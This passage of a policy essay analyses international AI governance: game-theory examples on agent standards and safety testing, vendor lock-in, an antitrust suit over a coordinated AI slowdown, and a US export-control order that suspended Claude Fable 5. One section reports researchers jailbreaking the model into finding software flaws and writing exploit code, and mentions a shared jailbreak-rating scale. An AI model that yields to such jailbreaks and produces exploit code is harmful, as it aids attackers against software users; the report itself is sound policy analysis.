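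Ho and colleagues suggest that states might restrict imports of AI from countries without an international certificate, much as they restrict airlines from countries with poor safety oversight. This could make an agreement effective even if some countries didn't join. It could also shut out the Kenyan exporter if Kenya's government couldn't afford a certification office. The rule would be much fairer if richer members helped to pay for one.

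Which countries count as "capable" also depends on the job. The United States, China and a few companies have most of what is needed to test whether a new model can escape its environment. They can't confirm that a cooperative in the Kenyan highlands exists or that its manager authorised a sale, but Kenya's company registry can, even though Kenya builds no leading models. A small group could therefore start joint work on dangerous capabilities, but a system for identifying AI agents needs the participation of the countries where the people and organisations they act for are based.

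An identity system could still start small and grow, as the telegraph union did from twenty signatories in 1865. Without published entry conditions and a vote on later changes, new members would have to accept rules written entirely by others. The G7 took a cautious step towards wider participation in 2026, when France involved Kenya, India, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea in its discussions. Kenya could speak at those meetings but had no vote in the G7.

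## Why do states and companies hold back?

Most governments and AI companies want agents from different countries to work together, and most also want them to be safe. They fall short of each goal for a different reason. Everyone gains from a common standard for working together, but each side would rather use its own. With safety, each side does best when only the others bear the burden.

### Choosing a standard

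Suppose the world's agents fall into two blocs. Bloc 1 has built its software around standard A and bloc 2 around standard B. They could also keep both standards and connect them through a gateway, which costs each bloc *c* to build and run. In this invented example, the benefits are:

| Outcome | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use A | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Both use B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Each uses its own, with no connection | 2 | 2 | 4 |
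| Each uses its own, with a gateway | 3.5 − *c* | 3.5 − *c* | 7 − 2*c* |

Without a gateway, both blocs are better off sharing either standard than using separate ones. Once they share one, nobody has to police the agreement, because a bloc that left on its own would see its payoff fall to 2. Agreeing on a standard is the difficult part, since each bloc may wait for the other to give in.

With a gateway, bloc 2 would get 3 by adopting A, but 3.5 − *c* by keeping B. If *c* is below 0.5, it keeps B, and bloc 1 keeps A for the same reason. When *c* is 0.2, each gets 3.3, for a total of 6.6, which is less than the 7 a common standard would give.

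Bloc 1 could compensate bloc 2 for switching. It could pay money, build parts of B into A, or give bloc 2's engineers a say over later versions. Bloc 2 would want more than 0.5 − *c*, and bloc 1 would offer less than 0.5 + *c*, so when *c* is 0.2, any compensation worth between 0.3 and 0.7 leaves both better off. But the two blocs together would gain only 2*c*, or 0.4, from the deal, and a better gateway would give them less reason to spend years negotiating.

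The example leaves out rivalry. Suppose each government values an outcome at its own benefit minus a fraction *w* of its rival's. Adopting the rival's standard is then worth 3 − 4*w*, and staying apart is worth 2 − 2*w*. If *w* is above 0.5, a government would rather stay apart than adopt the rival's standard. A cheap gateway is still better than staying apart for any *w* below 1, because it benefits both sides equally. Gateways may therefore survive political hostility better than common standards.

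The two-bloc analysis also leaves out everyone outside the blocs. A Kenyan exporter that sells to both might have to register its agent twice, and neither bloc considers that burden. The analysis also treats each bloc as a single decision-maker, although Huawei uses A2A while the Chinese government promotes its own standards.

In practice, gateways are inexpensive for some jobs but useless for others. *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (García-Herrero, 2026) argues that governments can close off hardware supply chains, but that software crosses borders too easily for the United States and China to separate completely. That seems right for messages and tool calls, but less so for identity, which depends on which countries' identity issuers each government accepts. The two countries could end up with connected message systems but separate identity systems.

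### Lock-in

Both blocs gained from a connection in that example, but a dominant company may not. Suppose it would cost the German roaster €10,000 to move its agent to another vendor, mostly to rebuild connections and replace lost records. Its current vendor can then charge up to €10,000 more than an equally good competitor before the roaster has a reason to leave. If a common standard cut the cost of moving to €2,000, the vendor could lose up to €8,000 from this customer, or €8 million across a thousand like it.

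Anthropic and Google still gave away MCP and A2A, presumably because they expected to gain more from wider use than they would lose from easier switching. Vendors have less reason to make an agent's memories and trading history portable, so lock-in will probably last longest there.

Customers' caution may add to this reluctance. Tech Policy Press reports that the question "where does our data go?" has become a significant barrier to adopting AI, and that buyers now focus more on reducing risk than on what a product can do. A roaster that thinks this way will often stay with the supplier it already knows.

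### Paying for safety

Suppose two AI companies can each run a thorough safety test that costs 3. Each test is worth 2 to each company, because an accident at either would damage public trust in the whole industry.

| | Company 2 tests | Company 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 tests** | 1 each | −1 for company 1, 2 for company 2 |
| **Company 1 doesn't** | 2 for company 1, −1 for company 2 | 0 each |

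Each company gains 1 by skipping its own test, whatever the other company does. Both therefore skip it and get 0, although each would get 1 if both tested. Unlike a common standard, a promise to test isn't self-enforcing, so someone has to detect cheating and impose a penalty greater than 1. Companies that expect to deal with each other for years could also threaten to stop testing if the other stops, but that works only if each can see what the other is doing.

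Real companies have more reason to pay for precautions than these two, because a developer whose own agent causes a scandal suffers more from it than its competitors do. Before launching its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. But companies also face pressure to skip costly precautions. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The signatories also asked the government to support a global effort to slow down automated AI development.

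Governments face the same temptation, because a country with looser rules may attract investment from stricter ones. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the research institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), describes how France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models because they feared for their competitiveness. The paper also shows how much more companies can spend than regulators. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the Act, while analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest $527 billion in 2026, or more than €1 billion a day.

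### A lawsuit over slowing down together

Companies could try to solve this problem by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law may forbid it. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in an essay to cooperate in slowing AI development for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued the companies in a federal court in California, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. The subscribers argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that customers will get less for their money.

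They object to a private agreement among competitors, which they call a "shortcut". They don't object if one company decides to slow down by itself, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law.

To win, the subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and public support for the same essay may not be enough. They also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination, but it seems weaker evidence because its signatories were asking for government action, which the subscribers say is acceptable.

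Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation. The companies therefore have no public rule that would slow everyone equally, and a private one could get them sued. Even if the suit fails, their lawyers will probably advise them to talk to each other less.

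Agreeing on a shared message format is much safer legally than coordinating on safety, because customers clearly benefit when products work together. This is another reason to expect faster progress on protocols than on safety.

### What American and Chinese officials want

American officials rejected global governance of AI on 25 June 2026 at the second summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said governments should treat AI as an opportunity, not mainly as something to restrict. He contrasted "digital sovereignty", in which a country tries to build and control every layer of its technology, with "innovation sovereignty", in which it contributes to new breakthroughs alongside trusted partners. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau dismissed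 the "myth of AI global governance" through the UN or the new organisation in Shanghai. He said that private companies, not governments, had built the most advanced AI, and that more than 20 countries supported the American initiative.

Part of this argument is sound, since few countries could afford to make their own chips, models and data centres, and most would do it badly. But American officials also have a more self-interested reason to avoid a treaty. As Wilkinson and colleagues point out, the United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself if it wants to. Trump has also warned that regulation could let China overtake the United States.

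Chinese officials argue that developing countries should have a larger role. When Premier Li Qiang proposed the Shanghai organisation in 2025, Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* described China's message as close to "AI for all". China also accuses the United States of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). This message appeals to governments that have had little say in the rules and whose companies build no leading models.

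China also has its own interests, since it wants the world to adopt its cheaper, open models. Just Security notes that China's image as a champion of international cooperation developed in direct opposition to American export controls. But Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to training methods or confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

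### Espionage and dependence

Spying is a serious obstacle to any agreement that needs inspections, because someone who can examine a model closely may also be able to copy it. American officials accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models. One method is to ask a model huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers. In April 2026, a congressional committee held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan (2026) published his testimony to that hearing in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

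A related fear is that agent infrastructure could expose companies' dealings. A foreign registry could learn which companies' agents trade with each other, and a gateway operator might be able to read their orders. A government could decide that the risk outweighs the benefit even if nobody has misused the data yet.

Amodei's essay immediately met with this distrust. He said a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation, but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on advanced chips. The Chinese foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". To China, a joint slowdown combined with chip controls could look like an agreement to stay behind.

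Dependence worries American allies as well. On the day Helberg urged them to rely on trusted partners, the US government was barring their citizens from using the two newest models from a leading American AI company.

### When a model disappears

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. A few organisations that defend against cyberattacks also got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the company received an export-control order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

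The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found in its own tests that less capable models could do the same. Still, officials had reason to be nervous, since Anthropic itself had warned earlier in the year about Mythos's skill at finding flaws (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026).

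Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

If the German roaster's agent had run on Fable 5, it would have lost its model late on a Friday night in Hamburg and got it back 19 days later, even if the agent had been perfectly reliable until then. The roaster could have switched to an older Claude model, which the order didn't affect, but its tests of the agent on Fable 5 would no longer have applied.

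Better credentials would not have solved the problem quickly. The order applied by nationality, so it covered a Kenyan citizen in Chicago but not an American in Hamburg. A credential that names a German company doesn't settle whose nationality counts when the company's AI agent acts. It could be the owner's, the buyer's or that of the employee who wrote the instructions. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would also require collecting more personal data.

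Anthropic doesn't dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants them to do it through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called Washington's decision "entirely arbitrary". The order gave no specific details of the danger, and the need for speed doesn't explain that omission, though it is a fair defence of acting without months of consultation when a government believes a model could help attackers.

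The rules stayed unclear afterwards. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved. In July, HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the government had not published the procedures or definitions for its voluntary reviews, which can last up to 30 days before a release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised the framework in early August but declined to make it public. A roaster can plan for a new model arriving a month late much more easily than for losing a model it already uses under criteria it hasn't seen.

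The obvious precaution is to have a second model. Two American models would give less protection than they appear to, because a single order could cover both. A model that the roaster downloads and runs on its own computers would keep working after such an order, and Chinese companies offer cheap ones. Export controls may therefore push some customers towards the competitors they are meant to hold back.

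### The gaps a year later

In an October 2025 article in Tech Policy Press, Benjamin Faveri and three co-authors listed four gaps in AI interoperability: political disruption, incompatible national rules, missing rules and representation, and weak security and trust.

Of the reasons for holding back, the lack of rules for agents has eased the most. Faveri and his co-authors found no adequate standards for delegation, consent or authentication. Since then, NIST has published guidance, payment companies have built systems for proving consent, and China has released national standards. These efforts overlap more than they fit together, but engineers now have specific approaches to compare.

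Political disruption has grown. The article warned that changes in American policy could disrupt existing cooperation, and eight months later the export-control order disrupted it within an evening.

Mutual recognition has made little progress. For example, the article noted that the EU and the American state of Colorado had each defined high-risk AI differently. It also found no official crosswalk, a table that matches each requirement in one law with its counterpart in another. A crosswalk is much easier to produce than mutual recognition but does less. Suppose the Kenyan exporter needs certificates for its agent in five markets, at €8,000 each. Under mutual recognition, one certificate would be enough. A crosswalk would save some paperwork, but the exporter would still have to pay €40,000 for all five, about a third of the price of a container of coffee.

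Poorer countries now have seats at the UN forum and in the Shanghai organisation, but engineers in technical working groups usually decide what goes into a credential, and few Africans take part in those groups. The article suggests funding wider participation. This would be cheap, since sending 20 engineers to three meetings a year at €5,000 a trip would cost €300,000 a year.

Money is one reason these countries are missing. Another is that many of them, as Wilkinson and colleagues observe, put access to computing power and data ahead of writing their own rules. That is a reasonable choice for a country that has few AI systems to regulate and depends on its suppliers, but it means others will decide what the country's exporters must prove.

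Faveri and his co-authors also say that the next few years will determine whether AI systems end up fragmented or interoperable, but they offer little evidence for such a short deadline. Gateways can connect systems that were developed separately, and TCP/IP overtook official internet standards that governments had already backed. Laws and certification offices are harder to replace than software, so the warning is more convincing for regulation.

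### Narrow agreements

Rivals can agree most easily on measures that don't make either side give up its lead. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Using the channel would not require either government to admit inspectors or give up a model. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also expected a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November.

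Both sides gain from having a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but each has reasons not to use it honestly. A government that reports an accident early helps everyone else, while it bears the embarrassment alone and may reveal what its models can do. The channel will therefore be most useful for incidents that the other side would discover anyway.

Companies have also found a narrow subject to work on together. After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If officials had used such a scale in June, they could at least have explained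 which score justified a withdrawal. But the companies are writing a scale that will be used to judge them, so governments should have their own experts check the scores.

### Mutual recognition and coalitions

Mutual recognition saves companies a lot of money, but it can take decades to set up. The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that included inspections of medicine factories. They didn't put that part fully into effect for human medicines until 2019, after officials had assessed each other's inspectors. Mutual recognition for AI agents could be harder, because the EU and the United States were close partners and medicine factories change far more slowly than AI agents.

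Mutual recognition of certificates also brings back the safety problem, because a lenient certifier gains business while the harm from a bad agent may fall on people abroad. Any such scheme therefore needs audits and a way to expel careless members. Governments could start by accepting each other's test results, which their own experts can repeat, and accept full certificates later.

Coalitions don't need to persuade everybody. In the safety example, import restrictions like those Ho and colleagues suggest would make testing the better choice if an untested company lost more than 1 by being shut out of the coalition's markets. Pax Silica's members have gathered around the idea that governments should restrict AI less, so it is not that kind of coalition. It might help its members share technology and standards, but it would also strengthen one of the two blocs.

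A coalition of buyers could lead American and Chinese suppliers to adopt the same format for agents' receipts. If Germany, Kenya and Singapore all required that format, suppliers in both countries would have a commercial reason to support it, and neither the United States nor China would have to accept the other's standard.

### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits will end the deadlock. They expect rapid progress only after an AI crisis has made inaction too damaging, so they want governments to prepare agreements now and keep them ready.

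The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules for banks. One comparison of earlier crises attributes this to harm that all the major powers shared, existing institutions, agreement about what had gone wrong, and people with the authority to act. COVID-19 was at least as urgent but produced little lasting cooperation. Governments argued about its origins, scientific advice became a political issue, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

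A ready-made agreement would have a fixed core, optional parts for different kinds of crisis, and an existing body to carry it out. Governments would agree in advance which events trigger it. They would give their AI testing institutes a formal role in emergencies and set up direct lines to each other and to companies. For a market panic like the one over the false frost report, the core could specify who may request a trading halt, whom they must notify and how long the halt lasts. Separate parts could cover coffee exchanges and payment networks, and national regulators would enforce them.

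The best precedent in the paper is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. American officials had a draft ready years before other governments supported the idea. But this precedent supports only part of the plan, because the amendment built on a successful 1987 treaty that has no equivalent for AI, and it followed a gradual change in politics rather than a disaster.

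The June export-control order is a better argument for preparation. The president had signed an order on reviewing new models only ten days earlier, and the procedures didn't exist yet. Officials improvised, and customers around the world lost a product overnight. An agreed threshold and a notice period would have made the same decision much less disruptive.

Drafting is still the hard part, because governments must agree on the main obligations before they have an agreement to keep ready. Wilkinson and colleagues would leave difficult questions about enforcement and sovereignty until countries decide whether to bring the agreement into force, so countries would face them in the middle of an emergency. Countries absent from the drafting might also have to accept the agreement in a hurry, so any emergency powers should expire after a fixed period unless the members renew them.

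The paper's plan also relies on a crisis that governments see as a shared danger. If agents running on an American model froze payments in China, Chinese officials might suspect an attack instead. There may also be no single crisis. Agents that placed a few thousand wrong coffee orders every month could eventually cost more than one dramatic crash, without ever giving governments a reason to use the draft.
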